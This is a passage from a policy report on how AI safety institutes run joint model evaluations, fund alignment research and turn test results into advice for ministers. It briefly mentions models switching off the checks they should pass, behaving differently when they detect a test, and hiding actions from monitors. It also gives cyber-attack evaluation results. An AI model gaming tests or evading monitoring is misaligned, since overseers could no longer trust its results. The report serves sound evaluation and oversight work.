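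A pass did not always show that the agent was safe. In tests on leaks of sensitive information, the weaker model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team found that the agent was often not capable enough in Farsi to carry out the harmful instruction. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. An institute that compared only the pass rates would have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

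This time there were two AI graders. One disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Canada's section of the report gives the better model's pass rate in English as 57 per cent, while France's gives it as 60 per cent. Neither section explains the difference, though the teams may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could grade.

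The United Kingdom led the other part, on hacking, which is the best evidence the Network has published on what changes a score. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). They first agreed on a standard set-up with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They then changed one setting at a time.

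The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68 per cent of the puzzles in Intercode but 11 per cent of those in Cybench. Both benchmarks test hacking, so two institutes testing the same model could report scores for "hacking ability" that differ by a factor of six.

The number of attempts also affected the results. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. An institute that gave each model one try per task would have got a different list of solved tasks each time it ran the test. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but another five reduced it very little.

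Other changes had less effect than the testers expected. New prompts lowered scores by 6 points at most. When the testers removed one of the models' tools, the models usually managed without it, for example by running Python through the command line, but they used many more tokens. Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference, because both models had stopped making progress before 1 million. However, both were fairly weak open models, and Seah and colleagues caution that stronger ones may benefit more from a higher limit.

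Temperature affected only one of the two models, E and F. Seah and colleagues report in their detailed results that Model E did worse at high temperatures, but they name Model F in their summary of key findings. The detailed results are probably right, since they include a 39 per cent fall in Model E's average score on Intercode between the lowest and highest temperature settings. A reader who saw only the summary would therefore probably adjust the wrong model.

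Faults in the tests, not the models, caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake spoiled four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues say the tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made both models look weaker than they were.

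### Who ran the models

Ten members took part in the exercises, in different roles. Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom did this in all three exercises. Canada and Kenya translated prompts, graded answers and wrote analyses, but the reports do not show either of them running a model. For the agent exercise, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, which Singapore then ran.

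Adan and colleagues acknowledge that a report may leave out some of a participant's work, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen their roles. But they argue that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute the ability to carry one out alone, and they recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would cost more and take longer to organise, which is a serious objection because a single institute can run everything on one platform and be sure that the settings are the same.

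A serious drawback of the central platform is that it cannot show whether Kenya and Singapore would get the same score if each ran the test itself. Singapore runs all the tests and others grade the answers, so the results show only whether graders agree. The hacking tests came closer to showing whether scores are comparable, because three members ran the same models.

Involving a local institute also helps catch mistakes. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the graders, though they do not claim that the lack of an Indian member caused the errors.

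### What the members agreed in San Diego

After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly;
- check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts;
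- report each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give the uncertainty and make the test realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of this, but it would have prevented some of the confusion in the hypothetical hacking test. An institute that had stated its purpose would have known whether to use the average or the number of tasks solved at least once, and its partner could have recalculated the score if the institute had explained its method.

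The members could not agree on five questions. The first was whether a test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators work this way, but others said that tests do not always measure risk. The other four were what evaluators with little money should do first, how much information they should share, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

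UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that three institutes have since offered. Singapore's institute explains how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. France's advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and to start with quick tests. Canada's argues for being as open as possible about purposes and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and working jailbreaks. These are the institutes' own views and do not bind the Network. The summary mentions no paper on risk models or standard reports.

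### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests, and it covers only automated tests, in which a program or an AI model grades the answers. It takes evaluators through the work in order.

**Setting objectives.** Evaluators first decide why they are testing, perhaps to compare two models or to judge whether one could help hackers. They then define exactly what they want to measure, such as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "scientific ability", which is too vague. Finally, they explain why the test measures this and what it leaves out.

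**Choosing tests.** Evaluators survey the public benchmarks, many of which come with free software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They should read some of the questions themselves. A test is of little use if the strongest models all get nearly full marks, or if a model may have seen the answers in training. It also needs enough questions to give a reliable result, and a human score is useful for comparison.

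Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. To compare how well models respond to a particular prompt, they must give every model that prompt. To learn the most that each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a badly chosen one can hide an ability. Two institutes with these different aims will get different scores even if neither makes a mistake.

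Evaluators should not tune their prompts on the questions they will use for the final score, because the prompt may then work only on those questions. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and saving the rest. This works badly for small tests. Saving 30 per cent of Cybench's 40 tasks would leave 12 for the final score, so a single task would move that score by about 8 points. The Network acknowledges that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

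**Running the test.** Evaluators should begin with a few questions to find faults, and run each question several times. They should record the model's exact version, the company hosting it, the temperature and other settings, and whether its safeguards were on, and keep the full transcripts. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample. For computing budgets, the guidance refers readers to later work by UK AISI in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, unlike in the 2025 exercise.

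Evaluators then look for problems that the score does not show. Models sometimes search for the answers online or switch off the checks they are supposed to pass. They may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. A hosting company may be running a faulty or compressed copy of the model, so the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

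A report should state the range of uncertainty, how the evaluators combined repeated attempts, and every change they made to the test. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results.

An institute could put most of this on one page and send it with the score. For the invented model that succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, the page might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find the most the model can do, not what an ordinary user would get from it |
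| Model | Exact version number; safeguards off; running on the developer's computers |
| Test | Attack on a simulated company network, version 2, in English |
| Tools and prompt | Command line and Python; prompt kept at the institute, where the partner may read it |
| Limit | 5 million tokens per attempt |
| Counting | Average over 100 attempts |
| Grader | A program checks whether the model reached the target; staff read 15 transcripts |
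| Left out | Three runs that crashed, which the testers repeated |
| Result | 20%, probably between 13% and 29% |

Under the guidance, evaluators should record their choices, but they still make most of those choices themselves. Two institutes could follow all of the guidance and still report scores of 15 and 63 per cent on the hypothetical hacking tasks, though their readers would be able to see why. Fixed settings would make scores easier to compare, but they would go out of date quickly and might suit some models better than others.

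The document's larger weakness is that it does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also leaves agents to other publications, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. These are the tests governments most need to assess the dangers that led them to set up institutes. The Network says it may cover some of these areas later, and after the Seoul meeting, which seems to have been their most recent, its members planned to work next on agents.

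### What passes between members

The Network's members exchange methods, translations, test questions and the results of joint exercises, according to the public record. There is no public record of them using the Network to exchange confidential results on unreleased models, although they could do so privately. In San Diego, they were still debating how much evaluators should share, and members that want to exchange sensitive information can use their bilateral agreements.

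Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed to design evaluations with the US institute, a plan that might have brought more results into the Network. According to Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with the whole Network "if desired". This was the company's description of a voluntary service, and it does not show that any developer used it.

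The Network also does not rank models, certify them as safe or tell governments which scores should worry them. It concealed which model got which result in its exercises, except in the pilot, which tested only one model. A government that joins should therefore expect training, tools and contacts, but not early warning of what the next model can do.

Members can still use the Network's methods to make their private exchanges more reliable. Before comparing scores on a confidential model, two institutes could each run the same open model on the same tasks. If one gets 30 per cent and the other 45, they should find out why before going further. If both get about 30 per cent on the open model but 20 and 50 per cent on the confidential one, their testing methods are less likely to be the cause of the gap. They should then ask the developer whether it gave both institutes the same version with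 the same safeguards.

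## Using research funding to fill gaps in knowledge

Suppose an institute tries 100 times to make a model break its safety rules and never succeeds. The testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a failure, which would take more than a thousand years at ten attempts each working day. Faster computers would help, but the institute needs a better statistical method, and its staff may be too busy with the next model to develop one.

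A government can pay university researchers to fill gaps in its knowledge. In February 2026 Canada funded Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta to adapt statistical tools for rare events to language models, as Brooks reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026). The grant is part of the Alignment Project, the joint fund that UK AISI leads.

### How the Alignment Project chose its researchers

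When UK AISI opened the fund in July 2025, it asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. One applicant complained that these questions were broad. UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it wanted proposals to fit its published research priorities but was open to other ideas. This is a sensible compromise, because the institute needs outside researchers to find answers it cannot specify in detail itself.

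At the launch, DSIT invited governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute grants, cloud computing or investment in start-ups. The public partners are UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British funder of high-risk research), the Canadian and Australian institutes, and CIFAR. The corporate partners are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The rest are philanthropies and private investors, including Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

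The fund grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million in February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, but the announcement does not break down the rest. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, and the fund supported 60. The supported projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

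Applicants first sent a short proposal. UK AISI's "research sponsors", specialists in the subject, judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans. To avoid favouritism, the sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications. A selection board made the final decisions.

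This separation is useful, but it came late in the process. UK AISI's own specialists judged the first stage, where about seven in eight applications failed. An institute is well placed to decide which problems matter to it, but it may overlook a proposal that questions its approach. It could reduce this risk by having an outside reviewer read a sample of the rejected proposals.

Successful applicants to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* could receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The programme also offers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models over the internet, and advice from the institute's researchers. The credits don't necessarily give a university access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, so a university that needs either must arrange it separately with the developer.

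Recipients report their results to UK AISI in stages. They usually speak to their research sponsor every month, and the fund pays them after they report on agreed milestones. At the end of the project, they submit a report on their findings, which the project team checks against the original plan.

### Canada's programme and UK AISI's smaller grants

Canada's government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent research programme alongside the country's AI safety institute. In the first year, CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026). The projects included a study of the reliability of 11 leading models and work on protecting vulnerable people who use companion chatbots.

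The programme initially covered known and emerging risks but not the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, as Lowey reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025). CIFAR has since moved closer to that subject by joining the Alignment Project, where its four projects each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second. Joining lets Canada use Britain's call for proposals and reviewers while paying for researchers at its own universities.

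CIFAR also funds social scientists, whom a testing institute might not think to consult. In March 2026 it awarded more than C$1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities, according to Davidson's *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (2026). The call for proposals, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), gave the most weight, 35 per cent, to the likely effect on society and only 15 per cent to the applicants' research record.

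UK AISI has two smaller grant programmes of its own. For the Challenge Fund, researchers propose work on gaps that UK AISI has identified. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund at £5 million. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute may use the results in its model tests and policy advice. The other programme, Systemic Safety, supports research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other services from AI failures. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports 20 initial awards of up to £200,000.

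| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund | CIFAR's social science call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, companies, philanthropies and investors | UK AISI | Canada's government, through CIFAR |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years |
| Who may apply | Researchers anywhere, including at companies | Universities and non-profit bodies anywhere | Academics at Canadian universities |
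| How results return | Regular reports to UK AISI; terms vary by funder | Progress meetings with UK AISI | Written reports to CIFAR and a talk to its research council |

### A foreign ministry as a funder

The UK Foreign Office pays for AI research too. It runs AI for Development with Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in lower-income countries. The programme supports researchers, many of them in Africa, who study how AI can improve services such as health and education, and how their own countries can use it responsibly.

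UK AISI wants to know what could go wrong with the most capable models. The Foreign Office is asking whether people in poorer countries benefit from AI, which may depend more on local languages and reliable internet connections than on the newest model. If the money counts as official aid, its main purpose must be the welfare of developing countries, so the Foreign Office could not spend it just to get early warnings for the UK government.

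The two kinds of research could still help each other. For instance, a Kenyan team that builds health services in Kiswahili could offer example conversations for future tests. Kiswahili is one of the languages in which the International Network's AI graders did worst. The Foreign Office would also gain contacts in countries without an institute. But researchers may lose local trust if people think they are collecting information for a foreign government, so the Foreign Office should tell the researchers from the start who will see their results.

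### Publication and dangerous findings

Publication terms differ even within the Alignment Project. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and the funder, and that work backed by private investors might involve commercial secrets. Researchers should agree on the terms before they accept the money, especially if a doctoral student needs to publish the results.

Under the standard grant agreement for DSIT-funded projects, researchers own what they produce and can publish papers without the department's approval. They may charge publishing costs to the grant. In return, the government receives a permanent, free licence to use and publish the work in support of other projects. The researchers must keep the department's confidential information secret.

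The government sees the results first, through the monthly reports. The agreement allows the department to share confidential information from researchers with other departments that need it, so the Foreign Office could learn about an important finding before publication. The clause does not mention foreign governments. The Australian and Canadian institutes also back the fund, so UK AISI should agree with the researchers at the start whether those institutes may see unpublished results.

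The agreement contains little about dual-use findings, which can be used for harm as well as good. It requires researchers to obey export-control law but has no separate procedure for a dangerous result. Yet the Alignment Project accepts studies of new threats. A team might look for ways a model could hide its actions from the people monitoring it, and find one that works. A paper describing it would help developers improve their monitoring, but an attacker could use it too.

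Reviewers could identify such projects before the grant begins. For these projects only, the grant agreement could give UK AISI 30 days to read each paper and ask the authors to remove working attack steps, without changing their conclusions. An outside scientist could settle disagreements. Some universities will object to any delay, and applying the rule to every grant would drive away good applicants. But if nobody raises the problem until the paper is finished, the researchers will reasonably see a request for changes as censorship.

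### Company money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for research into the faults of systems they build or sell. The companies could favour questions that suit them, and researchers who hope for another grant may soften their criticism. UK AISI has another reason to be careful, because it needs these developers' goodwill for its tests.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already examined, and did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. OpenAI also argues that independent researchers should pursue ideas that may not fit any one company's plans.

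The timing supports OpenAI's account. Applications had closed five months before the company announced its grant, so it is unlikely to have shaped the call as a funder. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been partners since the launch, so the timing does not rule out their influence. UK AISI's *How to apply* also allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. There is no evidence that a company used this to block an awkward project, though outsiders would find it hard to detect a low score given for that reason.

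The advisory board's membership raises a related concern about conflicts of interest, since it includes a scientist from Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, which received one of the grants. Under the published process, the assessment panel and the selection board make the decisions, not the advisers, and UK AISI told applicants that it would consider such conflicts from the first review. These safeguards would be easier to trust if UK AISI published who had stepped aside from which decisions.

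DSIT's agreement is stricter about outside contributions to the project. Recipients must declare them before accepting them, and the department may refuse any contribution. Recipients also need procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

Refusing all company money would mean funding fewer projects. If the fund's £27 million went to 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 grants of that size. Companies could also fund the same researchers directly, without a public panel. It therefore seems better to accept the money but keep companies out of the scoring, and to list who paid for each project so that others can check for a pattern.

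### Late results and lost findings

The Alignment Project announced its first awards nearly seven months after its launch. UK AISI recommended that projects last between six and 24 months, so those that began in February 2026 would finish between August 2026 and February 2028. Anthropic alone had announced at least five more models by October 2026, so a study of how one model behaved in February could be out of date before it was finished.

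Short projects can leave too little time to recruit researchers. When UK AISI recommended only four to six months for work that it paid for directly, applicants raised this problem, and UK AISI agreed that they could add time for recruitment to their plans. A funder can do more to keep results current by paying for methods that will work on future models, such as Jiang's statistics, and by setting aside money to repeat the main experiment on a newer model.

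The contract has to allow that repeat. Under DSIT's agreement, the department can change the funded work with reasonable notice, but recipients cannot change it themselves. If a team plans to test one named model and the developer withdraws it, the team must wait for an official to approve a replacement. The original plan could avoid this delay by specifying "the most capable model available to the team at the time".

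Universities are also unlikely to hire permanent staff for this work if they cannot tell when the next funding round will open. In February 2026 UK AISI promised that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August it had announced on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, but it also said that the first round had awarded more than £27 million, so the fund may have spent its money.

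Useful findings can also fail to get past the funder. Researchers in these programmes report to UK AISI or CIFAR, and neither the DSIT agreement nor CIFAR's call requires anyone to share findings with a science adviser or foreign ministry. The DSIT agreement lets researchers use grant money to meet ministers and officials and give them independent evidence, but not to lobby them. An adviser could therefore get a briefing without finding a new budget, but would first have to know that the research exists.

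The institute could ask researchers for a one-page summary in plain language with each final report, and send it to named contacts in the science adviser's office and the foreign ministry. The summary should state what the researchers found, how sure they are, and whether the finding applies to models now in use. If a project finds that a common test misses most rare failures, the institute should also tell both offices which of its earlier results relied on that test.

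## Turning test results into advice for ministers and diplomats

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a newer version. These results do not show that the model's success rate doubled in a month, though a busy official could easily tell a minister that it had. A science adviser has to explain why not and then give the minister more useful advice.

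An adviser who receives a test result first goes back to the original source to see what the testers did. The adviser then works out how uncertain the result is and what it means for a decision the minister has to make. Any recommendation should come last and be kept separate from the evidence, so that the minister can reject the advice without disputing the facts.

### Checking the source

Many officials will have read about the April result in the press. The trade magazine Computing ran it under the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. UK AISI's own account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and does not use the word "unprecedented". The headline has some basis, since no earlier model had completed this attack from start to finish. But a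 minister who hears that the testers called the capability unprecedented will expect them to defend that word.

The adviser also needs to know which version of the model the testers used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says the public argument about Mythos Preview arose partly because there were two versions, an "early" one and a much stronger "April" one. People who thought the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the early version. The scores UK AISI published in April seem to be for the early version, and those it published in May for the April version, so an adviser who files results by date alone will probably mix them up.

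### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Ten attempts reveal little about how often a model would succeed in a thousand. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 per cent Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the range are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

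For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The table gives the ranges for both versions and shows how much narrower they would be if UK AISI had made 50 attempts with the same proportion of successes.

| | Version reported in April | Version reported in May |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 95% range | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| 95% range if the same share had succeeded in 50 attempts | 19–44% | 46–72% |

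Other methods give slightly different ranges. The range of 3 to 56 per cent for the invented model that succeeded twice in ten attempts comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is more cautious and would give 7 to 65 per cent for three successes. Either method is acceptable, but an adviser who switches between them will make results look more or less certain for no good reason.

The two ranges for Mythos Preview overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so both versions could have the same true success rate. If that rate were 45 per cent and UK AISI tested each version ten times, the two scores would differ by three or more successes in about one comparison out of four. A rough calculation puts the change in success rate between the two versions anywhere from a fall of about a third to a nearly sixfold rise, a range that includes both a doubling and no change.

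The adviser can safely tell the minister that the newer version of Mythos Preview is stronger at cyber tasks, as UK AISI concluded. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the earlier version. The ten attempts on the first simulation cannot show how much stronger the newer version is.

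The success rate also leaves out how far failed attempts got, so an attempt that fails at the last of the attack's 32 steps counts the same as one that fails at the first. The version UK AISI reported on in April completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. An adviser who wants to compare two versions could ask the testers for this average.

### The other doubling

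A minister may hear about a different doubling, in the length of the tasks that models can complete, which UK AISI's May account also covers. The testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

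This doubling has much better support than the one from 3 to 6 out of 10, because it draws on many tasks and several models. When UK AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software task results from METR, a non-profit research group, imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

The estimate is weakest for the newest models, which are the ones ministers ask about. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and UK AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. UK AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. An adviser could say that the length of cyber tasks these models can complete has been doubling every few months in UK AISI's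 tests. The results do not show that AI hackers become twice as dangerous every few months, or when a model will manage a month-long attack.

### What the simulation left out

UK AISI built the simulated company network without active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and the testers explicitly told it to attack. These conditions make the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company.

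In another respect, the result may understate the danger. UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress up to that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing might do better. The two errors have opposite effects, but nobody knows how large either is, so an adviser cannot assume that they cancel out.

Advisers need to interpret a model's failures as carefully as its successes. The earlier version did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first, so the test revealed little about what it would have done once it reached the industrial ones. The result therefore does not justify telling an energy minister that the model could not attack power stations.

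A sound briefing on the May result could fit into two sentences:

A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a small company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. With so few attempts, the newer version's true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 31 to 83 per cent, but other tests also suggest that it is more capable. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, so the result shows a risk to weakly protected networks but not whether the model could succeed against well-protected ones.

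The adviser can keep the formula and the number of tokens in an annex. The second sentence probably matters more than the first, because the minister learns from it whose networks to worry about.

### Keeping evidence apart from recommendation

In *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science ask advisers to be clear about what they do not know. They also criticise policymakers who put off hard decisions by claiming that the science is uncertain when it isn't. Advisers can make such delays harder to justify by also stating what is certain. For example, the range for Mythos Preview's success rate is wide, but the model certainly completed the whole attack several times without human help, which is enough information for some decisions.

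The next step is to connect the finding to a decision. UK AISI treats the gap of four to seven months between closed and open models on cyber tasks as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in April, an open model may have it between August and November. An adviser can give a health minister these dates to help decide whether hospitals should replace their oldest computers this summer or wait for next year's budget. The adviser should explain that the dates assume the gap will last.

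Whether to spend the money is a political question. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a Canadian workshop, distinguishes in a footnote between technical estimates of a system's risks and benefits, which experts should make, and political decisions about how much risk society will accept. A minister could not learn from further testing how much disruption to hospitals is tolerable. The Royal Society similarly says that politicians weigh the evidence, whether a policy can work in practice, and their values.

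The Royal Society thinks it unreasonable to expect advisers to have no opinions, and asks only that they share them honestly and admit their limits. UK AISI's April account shows one simple way to do this. It gives the test results first, then, under its own heading, advice to install security updates, control access and keep logs, with a referral to the National Cyber Security Centre for more. Because the advice is separate, a reader who disagrees with it can still use the results.

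Diplomats can use the same two-sentence briefing abroad, but they also need to be able to answer follow-up questions. In the spring of 2026, a foreign government that heard about Mythos Preview would have wanted to know whether its own banks could use the model to check their defences. Anthropic was limiting access at the time, so an ambassador could have offered little help beyond the warning without knowing whom the government should ask.

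### The advisers' own networks

Science advisers in foreign ministries have a network, the Foreign Ministries Science and Technology Advice Network (FMSTAN). It grew out of a meeting called in 2016 by the science adviser to the US secretary of state, and new members join by invitation. Applicants go through the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), a broader association for people who advise governments on science. INGSA describes FMSTAN as an informal community whose members compare how they work, coordinate their science diplomacy, and make the case for having advisers inside foreign ministries.

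INGSA's *FMSTAN Meetings* lists FMSTAN meetings at an ocean conference in Oman, at the site of the ITER fusion reactor in France, and in Kigali, where almost 30 members and observers attended in 2024. None of the listed meetings had frontier AI as its stated theme. The most encouraging precedent is from the Covid-19 pandemic, when members moved their meetings online and asked one another for advice. According to INGSA, this made the network more active and useful. Members could presumably do the same if a dangerous model appeared.

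On 17 December 2025, FMSTAN met in Copenhagen with a sister network of science advisers and science diplomats in EU foreign ministries. People from more than 30 countries took part, in person or online. INGSA's *Join FMSTAN and EU Network* reports that Denmark's technology ambassador spoke about the growing influence of companies in world affairs, and that a Kenyan ambassador discussed topics including AI in modern diplomacy. It does not mention test results for frontier models.

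Japan sent Matsumoto Yoichiro, then science and technology adviser to the foreign minister. He discussed science diplomacy with his counterparts and spoke at a conference about research security, the protection of research from theft and misuse (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Visit of Prof. Matsumoto, Science and Technology Advisor to the Minister*, 2025). In March 2026 he called on his advisory board to complete its recommendations on science diplomacy (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The 2026 source also does not mention frontier models.

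The clearest published contact between Japan's foreign ministry and its AI Safety Institute was at a lunch hosted by the ministry's economic diplomacy division. Foreign officials visiting Japan for a meeting linked to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree rules for advanced AI, exchanged views there with the institute and three research bodies. The event is minor, but it suggests that a foreign institute looking for the right person in Tokyo should not assume it is the science adviser.

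INGSA's recent work is also mostly on other subjects. In 2026 it added reports on democracy and on training for younger researchers to its library, and in June its European branch co-hosted a workshop in Bremen on giving science advice in difficult settings. Such training would help someone who has to explain a result of 6 out of 10 to an impatient minister, though it was not designed for that.

Little is public about what these networks do on frontier models, and they may do little. But FMSTAN is informal and closed to outsiders, so its members could easily discuss a test result without publishing anything. An institute would be unwise to send it confidential findings, because the network has published no rules for protecting them. It could be very useful for sharing findings that are already public. More than 30 countries were represented in Copenhagen, and many of them have no institute.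 If UK AISI had sent FMSTAN a two-sentence briefing with its May results, advisers in those countries could have corrected the "doubled" claim before it reached their ministers.

### Foresight

Test results describe existing models. Governments consider what may come later using foresight, which means working through several possible futures without trying to predict which one will happen.

Britain's Government Office for Science produced its first set of AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, to accompany DSIT's discussion paper *Frontier AI*. The office consulted more than 70 experts. The work started from five major uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would become, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Discarding those that made no sense left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In its *AI 2030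 Scenarios Report*, the office admits that working quickly may have caused it to miss some evidence, and that it deliberately left out any future that was mostly pleasant.

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026, this time working with UK AISI and DSIT. The five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task and has hidden goals of its own. The office does not estimate how likely each one is. It assumes that the UK government takes no action, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

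The scenario report recommends three exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead to it, test a policy against all five scenarios to find where it fails, or introduce a sudden shock and see what fails. In her foreword, Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, writes that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to test their policies. She does not name any of those policies, so an outsider cannot tell whether the scenarios changed a decision.

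In the "Take-Off" scenario, the US government controls the strongest models from 2029 and gives its Five Eyes partners limited access several months later. The office published the scenario three days after the US export-control order that took Anthropic's newest models offline. That September, the White House asked for models to be held back from UK AISI, which was much milder than the scenario but happened about three years earlier. A department that had tested its plans against "Take-Off" in June would already have had to consider how to manage without early access.

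Canada has done similar work. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, researchers and people from AI companies considered futures ranging from a halt in progress to AI that nobody can control. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the group's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of scenarios, "including the possibility" of human-level or superhuman AI within five years. Their account covers the discussion, not what the government did afterward. *Foresight on AI* (2026), by the government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, offers four more scenarios and also presents them as tools for decision-makers, not predictions.

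Such caveats are easily lost. A later policy brief, the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, says the workshop concluded that governments must prepare now for "human-level or superhuman systems within five years". It omits the words "the possibility of", so a hurried reader would take the scenario for a forecast. An adviser who uses foresight should therefore put the caveat in the sentence that people are likely to copy.

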